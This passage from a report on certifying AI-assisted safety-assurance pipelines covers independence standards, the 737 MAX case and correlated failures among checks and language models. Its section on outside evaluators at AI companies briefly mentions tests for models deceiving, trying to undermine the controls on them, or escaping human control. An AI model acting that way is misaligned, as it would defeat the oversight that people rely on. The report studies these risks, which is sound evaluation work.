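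The NRC is also under pressure to decide quickly. A 2024 law requires it to speed up licensing, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), and a 2025 presidential order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The government has also proposed cutting nearly 200 of the agency's posts, according to an opinion article in Fierce Network. If AI doubled the number of pages applicants submitted and the NRC had a tenth fewer reviewers, each page would get less than half as much human attention as before.

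### Tests an official can apply

An official can decide separately for each part of the case whether to accept AI. Tan divides an engineering project into small units and, before work starts, sets rules for each one on whether AI may take part, how people or tools will check its output, and what happens if the evidence is insufficient. In a trial on part of an aircraft wing, an AI model wrote the program that defined the shape, and it passed 23 automatic checks. Established software then calculated the stresses. The results looked favourable, but the team had not shown that a finer calculation would give nearly the same answer, so the rules did not allow a pass and an engineer had to judge the result.

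For the example fleet, the official could let the pipeline collect evidence and rebuild the argument every week, as long as only the results had changed. A model could suggest defeaters and draft new text, but a named engineer would have to approve and explain any new claim or step. The official should first test this arrangement in several ways.

The simplest test is to follow a sample of claims back to the raw evidence. To check the claim that this week's version completed 3,000 encounters without failure, the official would open the test logs, count the encounters and confirm the version. If a case has 110 pieces of evidence and five are wrong, checking 30 at random gives an 80% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to 27%. The official should therefore always check the evidence for the most important claims, and use random samples for the rest.

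Engineers could also test the tool by introducing faults into a copy of the case. They could replace a test log with last week's, change the avoidance software without changing its test plan, or make one encounter fail. The tool should mark the affected claims as unsupported each time. If the tree of claims stays the same, the tool is missing a link. The PRISM2GSN plugin would probably miss the software change, because changing the model does not trigger it.

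The official can test an AI reviewer the same way as human reviewers, by planting false claims in the assurance case, such as "all approved routes avoid gliding areas" when one route crosses one. The official then has a list of known flaws, which Yu and colleagues lacked. The AI should also review an unaltered copy, to show how often it raises false alarms.

The same planted flaws can also show whether reviewers rely too much on AI. One group of engineers reviews the case without AI help, and a similar group first receives an AI report that lists no flaws. If the first group finds 14 of 20 planted flaws and the second finds 9, the AI report is probably making the human review worse. The groups should be large enough that one unusually good reviewer can't change the result.

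Finally, the official can ask the engineer who approved an argument to explain it without consulting the document or the AI. The official could ask, for example, why the guard does not protect against a broken transponder, or which result would ground the fleet. An engineer who cannot answer should not have approved the argument, even if every statement in it is true.

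## Decide which checks need independent people

An engineer who can explain the safety case may still be a poor judge of it. The same engineer may have helped to write the specification, may report to the manager who promised a release date, or may lose a bonus if the fleet stays on the ground. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, deals with these problems as three kinds of independence:

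- Technical: the checkers did not help to build the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and, where possible, use their own tools.
- Managerial: the checkers belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine and reports its findings without the developer's approval.
- Financial: somebody other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so the developer cannot cut it after bad news.

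A colleague from another project may have only technical independence. A consultancy that the operator hires and can dismiss lacks financial independence, even if its management is completely separate.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 requires somebody to assess whether a protective system is safe enough, and sets out how independent that person must be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the standard's table for the stages in which engineers design and build the system. In words, it requires:

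| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person |
| SIL 2 | A separate person or, in harder cases, a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department or, in harder cases, a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

Harder cases are those where the developers lack experience of similar designs, or where the design or technology is unusually complex or new. According to the equipment maker Omron, a "separate organisation" can be an in-house group if its management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. The standard therefore does not require full financial independence, even at SIL 4.

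The example fleet's target is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and its software is new and complex, so the official should require assessment by at least a separate department. For earlier stages, including the hazard analysis, IEC has another table, based on how many people a failure could kill. A collision with an airliner could kill hundreds, so a separate organisation would have to assess the hazard analysis whatever the SIL.

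DO-178C states how many of its objectives somebody must meet "with independence":

| Software level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

For verification, independence only means that someone other than the author does the checking, and that person can be a close colleague. At levels C and D, every objective that requires independence concerns quality assurance, whose staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected.

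ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D. At grade D the assessor has to come from a different department or organisation. At grade C a different team is enough, at grade B the standard only recommends an assessment, and at grade A it neither requires nor recommends one. However, the review of the hazard analysis needs the highest independence at every grade. This makes sense because the hazard analysis determines the grade, so without an independent review a team could avoid outside assessment by grading its own hazards too low.

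### When a tool may replace a person

DO-178C lets a tool do the work of an independent checker. But if the tool replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output, the developer has to "qualify" it, which means producing evidence that the tool can be trusted for that job. How much evidence depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. For level A software:

| What a fault in the tool could do | Qualification level |
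|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft's software | 1, the strictest |
| Miss an error, when the developer also uses the tool's result to skip other checks | 4 |
| Miss an error, with no other checks skipped | 5 |

Even at level 5, the user has to write down what the tool must do and show that it does so in the setting where they will use it. A program that checks whether every line of code obeys a naming rule can pass this test easily. So can a proof checker, although somebody still has to check the specification. An AI reviewer that misses about 28% of ordinary bugs fails if it is required to report every dangerous fault. It may pass if it is only required to report some faults, but then a report that it found no faults cannot replace a human review.

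The operator can still use an unqualified AI reviewer as an extra check, provided that people carry out all the required ones. To count the tool's checks toward those requirements, the operator has to keep the same version of the tool, because a supplier that changes the model has in effect replaced the checker. A reviewer built on the model that wrote the code lacks technical independence, because it may overlook the same problems the model overlooked when writing the code.

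### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, false readings from a sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every detail of a new airliner, so US law lets it authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they acted for the FAA. The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on, and by November 2016 it had handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

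Boeing changed MCAS during those years. The first design acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle and the g-force was high. It could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where g-forces are small, so engineers removed the g-force condition. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. After that, one false reading from a single sensor was enough to set MCAS off.

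Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. A failed sensor also sets off several other warnings, so the pilots in the accidents had to work out much more than the test pilots did. A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee said that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about that test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

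In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS, and wasn't involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had been made stronger, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff, though a jury acquitted the only one charged.

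The employees who kept quiet about the ten-second test lacked managerial and financial independence, since Boeing controlled their careers. The FAA's certification engineers had both kinds, but they were judging an out-of-date description. Giving them, rather than Boeing's staff, the final approval would not have helped unless somebody had also told them about the new design. The fleet's official could be in the same position if an outside assessor approved version 12 of the specification but the pipeline now builds from version 31.

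Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command. The FAA must review assumptions about how people will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. It also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with them.

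An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this group in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still influence the employees' pay. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, it let the company issue them again in alternate weeks.

### How good the evidence for independence is

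There are few direct studies of independent verification and validation (IV&V) of software. In the early 1980s, Page, McGarry and Card tried it on ground software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and found that it added cost without a clear gain in reliability. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues reported better results from a small comparison in 1999. Faults in the software that had IV&V were found earlier and fixed faster, and the software ended up more robust. Both studies were too small to settle much, and neither involved software whose failure could kill hundreds of people. Independent checkers also report how many faults they find, but these counts don't show how many the developer would have caught later.

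Better evidence on financial independence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging software. But the trial was randomised, unlike the software studies, and the effect was large.

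Airliner software has a good safety record, but nobody has flown a comparable fleet without independent checks on its software, so the record cannot show how much those checks contributed.

A serious flaw can also go unnoticed for a long time in a system with a clean record. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring 119 people. Australian investigators found that the flight-control computers could not correctly handle one rare pattern of false data from a sensor unit. The flaw had caused such a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours. That is close to the 30 million failure-free hours the example fleet would need to support its target.

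Assessors need skill as much as independence. Carroll argues that security assessors rarely combine expertise in the newest software, knowledge of the threats, an understanding of the mission and mastery of the official process, and that the result is "compliance theater rather than real security". For example, an assessor might telephone to confirm that a control exists without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Carroll's evidence is qualitative, drawn from documents and practitioners' accounts, so it does not show how common this problem is. It is consistent with GAO's finding that officials vouched for their systems by listing the controls they had applied.

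Carroll proposes that AI "red teams" attack each system continuously while human assessors supervise and audit them. This would make better use of scarce experts, though Carroll accepts that some people would still need deep technical knowledge. The check would be independent only if someone other than the developer chose the AI's targets and received its results first. Like fuzzing, this approach is better at finding ways to break into a system than at finding what could make it collide with something, because a dangerous manoeuvre may give no clear sign of failure.

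Regulators face the same shortage of skill. In *Inside the Pyramid*, a post for a University of York programme on autonomous systems, Smith (2022) favours more automation and less manual audit. Smith also warns that a vaguer meaning of "safe enough" gives industry more room to lobby or even to capture the rules. Smith wants regulators who know what to ask and can challenge the answers.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

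If a frontier model replaced the fleet's remote pilots, the official would need an independent assessment of that model, but the company that built it holds most of the evidence. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI rested entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. It proposed a central body to accredit and fund assessors, similar to the arrangement in Gujarat.

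Some assessors now work inside the companies. The nonprofit METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, a weakness that the company's own process had let through. METR expected the company to revise the text.

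In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says evaluators are independent if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

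The first published result was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's team spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment apart from free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

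A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's, though METR has less reason to flatter the company.

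OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms differ:

- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
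- Apollo has six people there for four months. Its subject is whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

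OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concern by December that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, an official should treat the lack of a finding as missing evidence, not as a clean report.

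Refusing payment solves only part of the financial problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026) replies in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members have ties to the AI industry through donors and former staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that the forum's detailed standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. These criticisms don't show that any evaluator has softened a report, but the hope of another invitation is a conflict of interest that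 will last as long as companies choose their evaluators.

More access would not solve every problem, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An aviation assessor can check a design against 71 objectives, but an assessor inside an AI company has no such list and must invent part of the test.

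### What to keep outside the pipeline

An outside organisation could hardly examine all of the fleet's weekly updates. It can control the things that the pipeline measures each update against, most of which change far less often. The official should keep these in the hands of people whom the developer does not manage or pay, apart from the outside penetration tests that a cATO already requires:

- Review of the hazard analysis and the specification, before first approval and whenever either changes. The pipeline takes both for granted.
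- The rule that separates minor updates from those needing fresh approval. Boeing's change to MCAS shows what can happen when a growing change keeps its old description.
- Assumptions about people, such as how fast a remote pilot reacts. Testers should reproduce the whole failure, with all its alarms.
- A private set of test encounters and planted faults. If the developers can see them, they can tune the software to pass.
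- Checks on the simulator and the oracle, including comparisons with real flights.
- The guard's specification, and a second run of its proof on a computer that the developer does not control.
- Qualification of any tool that replaces a human check, with a new decision when its supplier changes it.
- A direct copy of raw incident data from the aircraft, so that the operator cannot filter out bad news.
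- A private channel through which engineers can report a worry to the official without their manager's permission.
- The power to stop a release, and the choice and payment of the assessors. The operator can pay into a fund, as long as somebody else decides who receives the money.

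## Calculate what several weak checks add up to

Even if outsiders held those controls, the weekly checks would still be automated, and each misses many faults. A supporter of automated assurance could reply that no single check has to be good, because the operator can easily run many of them and a fault must get past every one to reach an aircraft. On this view, five weak checks might be as good as one rigorous check.

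Suppose two checks each miss 20% of dangerous faults, and the pipeline stops an update if either check flags a fault. If the second check also misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, only 4% get past both. With five such checks, about 1 fault in 3,000 gets past all of them.

This calculation assumes that faults missed by the first check are no harder to find than the others. Often the first check missed them because they are hard to find, in which case the second will probably miss them too (a correlated miss). In every row below, each check on its own misses 20% of dangerous faults. The last column again assumes that 1 update in 100 would introduce such a fault.

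| Dangerous faults | Escape two checks | Escape five checks | Chance of at least one in 52 passed updates, with two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard to find | 4% | 0.03% | 2% |
| Half always caught, half missed 40% of the time by each check | 8% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 5% invisible to every check, the rest missed 16% of the time | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% invisible to every check, the rest always caught | 20% | 20% | 10% |

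Testing each check separately would give a miss rate of 20% in all four cases, so an official who knows only those rates cannot tell which row applies. The invisible faults matter most when there are many checks. In the third row, five checks let through more than 150 times as many faults as in the first, and a hundred checks of the same kind would still let through 5% of faults.

Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If five checks each independently and wrongly stopped 2% of good updates, together they would hold up about five a year.

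### Why some faults escape every check

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied "N-version programming", in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority result. The same reasoning applies to checks.

Let θ be the chance that a check, picked at random from all checks of its kind, misses a particular fault. Two checks picked separately both miss that fault with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the faults gives:

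share escaping both = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the second row of the table, θ is 0 for half the faults and 0.4 for the other half. Its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.04, so the share of faults escaping both checks is 0.2² + 0.04, or 8%. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, the variance is above zero and two checks of the same kind miss more faults on average than independence predicts, even if their developers copied nothing from each other.

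Even rare shared failures can greatly increase the number of programs a majority vote needs. In Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed that programs failed independently would order five to get below one failure in a billion by majority vote, but the system would need 17. Eckhardt and Lee invented this pattern of failures because nobody had measured a real one.

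If some inputs make more than half of all programs fail, adding programs to a vote can make the system worse. A pipeline that stops whenever any check flags a problem avoids this, because adding a check cannot let more faults through.

When two checks are of different kinds, fewer faults can escape both than if their misses were independent. The share escaping both is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which is negative when one kind is good at finding what the other misses. Suppose half of the dangerous faults are memory errors and half are logic errors. A static analyser misses 5% of the memory errors and 35% of the logic errors, and a simulation does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but 1.75% of faults escape both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

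### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 random tests before entering the experiment and then ran on a million more.

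Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect if they failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities.

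Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment was small, the programming casual and the testing inadequate. They said their own, stricter experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, although its inputs may have been unusually hard. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already done their own testing.

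Their best reply is that the critics had counted identical faults, not tests on which several programs failed together, and that two different faults can cause failures on the same input. NASA later ran the same kind of analysis on 20 programs from four universities, with one of the critics taking part, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Duplication still reduced failures in the experiment. According to the figures in the reply, three programs voting together failed on about 1 input in 25,000, compared with 1 in 1,400 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed on roughly 1 input in 700,000. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines.

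In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry tests. On a million new tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle. This mistake occurred in all three languages.

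Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing one bad program, but it did not remove the shared mistake, and nearly a third of the groups still failed, about 415 times each on average.

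### How often language models make the same errors

In the earlier test on 265 code changes, all eight AI reviewers missed the same 23 flaws, which is a sign of shared errors. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have missed only about four flaws, even if every reviewer except the best had been as bad as the worst.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on other tasks and also found shared errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

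*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. An operator should therefore investigate an objection even if only one reviewer raises it, because a majority can outvote the only model that is right.

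*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges gave as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

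The evidence closest to the pipeline's work comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated voting among three or five of the programs. Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, where a safety engineer most wants an independent check.

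Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, and a model can get a program wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question. Many of the models in both studies are much weaker than current ones. The correlations from these studies are therefore not reliable enough to use in a calculation about collision-avoidance software, but they are good reason not to assume that checks fail independently.

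A natural remedy is to take the second reviewer from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. If two reviewers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share escaping both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Using one method of reading the models' internal signals, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

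The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two reviewers each miss 20%, cutting the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both miss rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. An operator choosing a second AI reviewer should therefore check its miss rate before considering who made it.

### When related models write the code, the tests and the review

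Suppose the fleet's specification forbids descending below 150 metres but does not state whether this is measured from the ground or from sea level. An AI model assumes sea level and writes the code accordingly. A related model writes tests on the same assumption, and the code passes. A third compares the code with the tests and the specification and finds no conflict. Over a plateau 400 metres high, the software could then order a descent into the ground.

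Knight and Leveson warned in their reply that if programmers are likely to make a certain error, the people who construct the tests are likely to make it too. Related models may be more alike than two people, since they may share training data and methods as well as the specification.

For example, suppose 70% of dangerous faults are slips, such as a wrong variable name, and 30% are misreadings of the specification. Suppose also that the AI-written tests and the AI reviewer each miss 5% of the slips and 80% of the misreadings, so each misses 27.5% of all dangerous faults. If their misses were independent across all faults, 7.6% would escape both. But 19.4% escape both if the misses are independent only within each type of fault, and nearly all of those are misreadings.

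The operator could now add a third check:

| Third check | Missed by that check alone | Escape all three |
|---|---|---|
| Another related AI reviewer | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| Tests by an engineer who works from the hazard analysis and misses 30% of each kind | 30% | 5.8% |

The engineer's tests are slightly worse on their own but far more useful here, because they catch most of the misreadings. The percentages are invented, and a real operator would have to measure them. Either way, the operator should ask which faults each new check can find that the existing ones cannot.

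### Two-legged arguments

Britain's nuclear regulator has long expected the safety argument for software in a reactor's safety systems to combine two kinds of evidence, called "legs". The first is "production excellence", evidence that the developers used sound methods, followed good standards and tested thoroughly. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people separate from the supplier examine the finished software, for example with their own static analysis and statistical tests, in case the first leg is wrong.

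For the example fleet, the pipeline's records would belong to the first leg. An outside team could provide the second by testing the finished software in a different simulator, with encounters the developers had never seen. A second AI reviewer inside the pipeline would not count as a second leg, because it would depend on the same specification and staff.

Legs can share weaknesses just as checks can. If the official has a 10% doubt about each leg and the doubts are independent, there is a 1% chance that both legs are wrong. But if half of each doubt concerns a hazard analysis that both legs rely on, the chance is about 5%.

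In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims…* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled an argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on verification. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt by two thirds. In others, adding a second leg that entirely supported the claim reduced their confidence in it. They took no position on how often this happens with real experts and systems.

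An example shows how good news can lower confidence. The official wants to know whether the fleet's software fails in no more than 1 encounter in 1,000. From experience, the official believes that acceptable software of this kind fails in 1 in 2,000 and bad software in 1 in 100. There is also a 5% chance that the oracle is broken and passes everything. A team careless enough to build a broken oracle has probably built bad software too. The official's starting beliefs are:

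| | Acceptable software | Bad software |
|---|---|---|
| Working oracle | 85% | 10% |
| Broken oracle | 1% | 4% |

The official begins with 86% confidence that the software is acceptable. After 1,000 encounters without a reported failure, confidence rises to 93%, because a working oracle would almost certainly have reported a failure by then if the software were bad. After 10,000 such encounters, confidence drops to 28%, because even acceptable software should have failed about five times. The official now suspects that the oracle is broken, and bad software is more likely if it is.

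More tests with the same oracle would make this worse. The operator should instead give the oracle some encounters known to be failures. If the oracle rejects them, the official can discard the second row of the table, and 1,000 clean encounters then leave almost no doubt.

### Measuring the overlap with planted faults

Engineers can use the planted faults that measure each check's miss rate to measure how much the checks' misses overlap. They run every check on every faulty copy, even after one check has flagged it, and record which checks missed which faults. People should decide whether an AI reviewer has really identified a fault, because Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

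Suppose that engineers plant 200 faults and that two checks miss 40 each. Nogueira and colleagues use a simple formula for the number that both would miss by chance:

expected overlap = 40 × 40 / 200 = 8

If both checks miss the same 16, the overlap is twice what independence predicts. An overlap that large would happen less than once in 1,000 trials if the checks were independent, so the official should reject independence. The best estimate of the share that escapes both checks is 16 out of 200, or 8%, with a likely range of about 5% to 13%. This estimate needs no assumption about how the checks are correlated.

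The operator also has to count the faults that escape every check, because the overlaps between pairs of checks don't determine that number. Suppose there are four faults and three checks. If the first check misses faults 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, fault 1 escapes all three. If the third check misses 2 and 3 instead, no fault escapes all three. In both cases, each check misses two faults and each pair of checks has exactly one missed fault in common.

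Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. But the 5.2% came from only 17 of 330 problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%.

A better pipeline lets fewer faults escape, which makes the relative uncertainty in its escape rate larger. If 3 of the 200 planted faults got past all five checks, the best estimate of the rate would be 1.5%, but the likely range would run from 0.3% to 4.3%, with the top about 14 times the bottom. All three might be misreadings of the specification, and if engineers had planted only 20 misreadings, they would know very little about what share of misreadings escape.

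If engineers reuse the same planted faults and improve every check until it catches them, each miss rate falls, but the checks may become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the same trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. This is another reason to keep some planted faults hidden from the developers, and the operator should also replace them regularly.

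Checking for contradictions can also reveal some shared errors without planted faults. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The operator could ask two AI reviewers in one session whether an update can bring aircraft closer together than the limit, and in a separate session whether it cannot. This method finds only contradictions, so it misses errors when both reviewers consistently give the same wrong answer.

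None of these methods can confirm independence at the failure rates the fleet needs. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the most the example fleet can tolerate, a hundred years of continuous testing would still probably show no joint failure. An engineer could easily take that clean record as proof of independence and judge the system a thousand times safer than it is.

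## Weigh weaker evidence against the cost of delay

Stronger evidence usually takes longer to collect. If the fleet's operator has written a repair for a known fault, the aircraft keep flying with that fault until the official approves the repair. An official who asks for another month of testing therefore also accepts the risk of flying with the fault during that month.

### How long approvals take

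Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who blamed software for a number of civilian deaths and said that fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". The quotation comes from a podcast interview with Bryon Kroger, whose company promotes faster authorisation. It doesn't include the system, place or date, so nobody can check whether the fixes would have saved those people. Carroll writes only that the deaths may have been preventable. The account plausibly illustrates the danger, but it doesn't show how often such delays cause deaths.

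Carroll searched public and internal government records for typical approval times and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. People also measure approval time from different starting points. A contractor might win a contract in January, learn the security requirements in July, submit a complete application in December and receive its ATO the following February. The programme manager would count 13 months, the contractor seven and the authorising official two.

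One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found that approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to official portals. For those that took over a year, respondents also blamed unclear or inaccessible requirements. The survey is small, and the 36-month maximum doesn't show how long approval typically takes.

Reformers often cite an "ATO in a day" or a "90-day authorization". Carroll found that nearly all such claims concern programmes that had already built automated pipelines and established a relationship with an official. A newcomer first has to find an official with the right authority and enough time, and at least one programme faced a backlog of more than a year. Carroll concludes from practitioners' accounts that the early, administrative steps take a disproportionate share of the time before a first ATO.

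Much of this waiting produces no evidence. The official learns nothing about the software while the supplier waits a month for a password. Removing such delays would speed up approval without weakening the evidence behind it, so it should come before any proposal to cut testing.

### The 2026 law on delays

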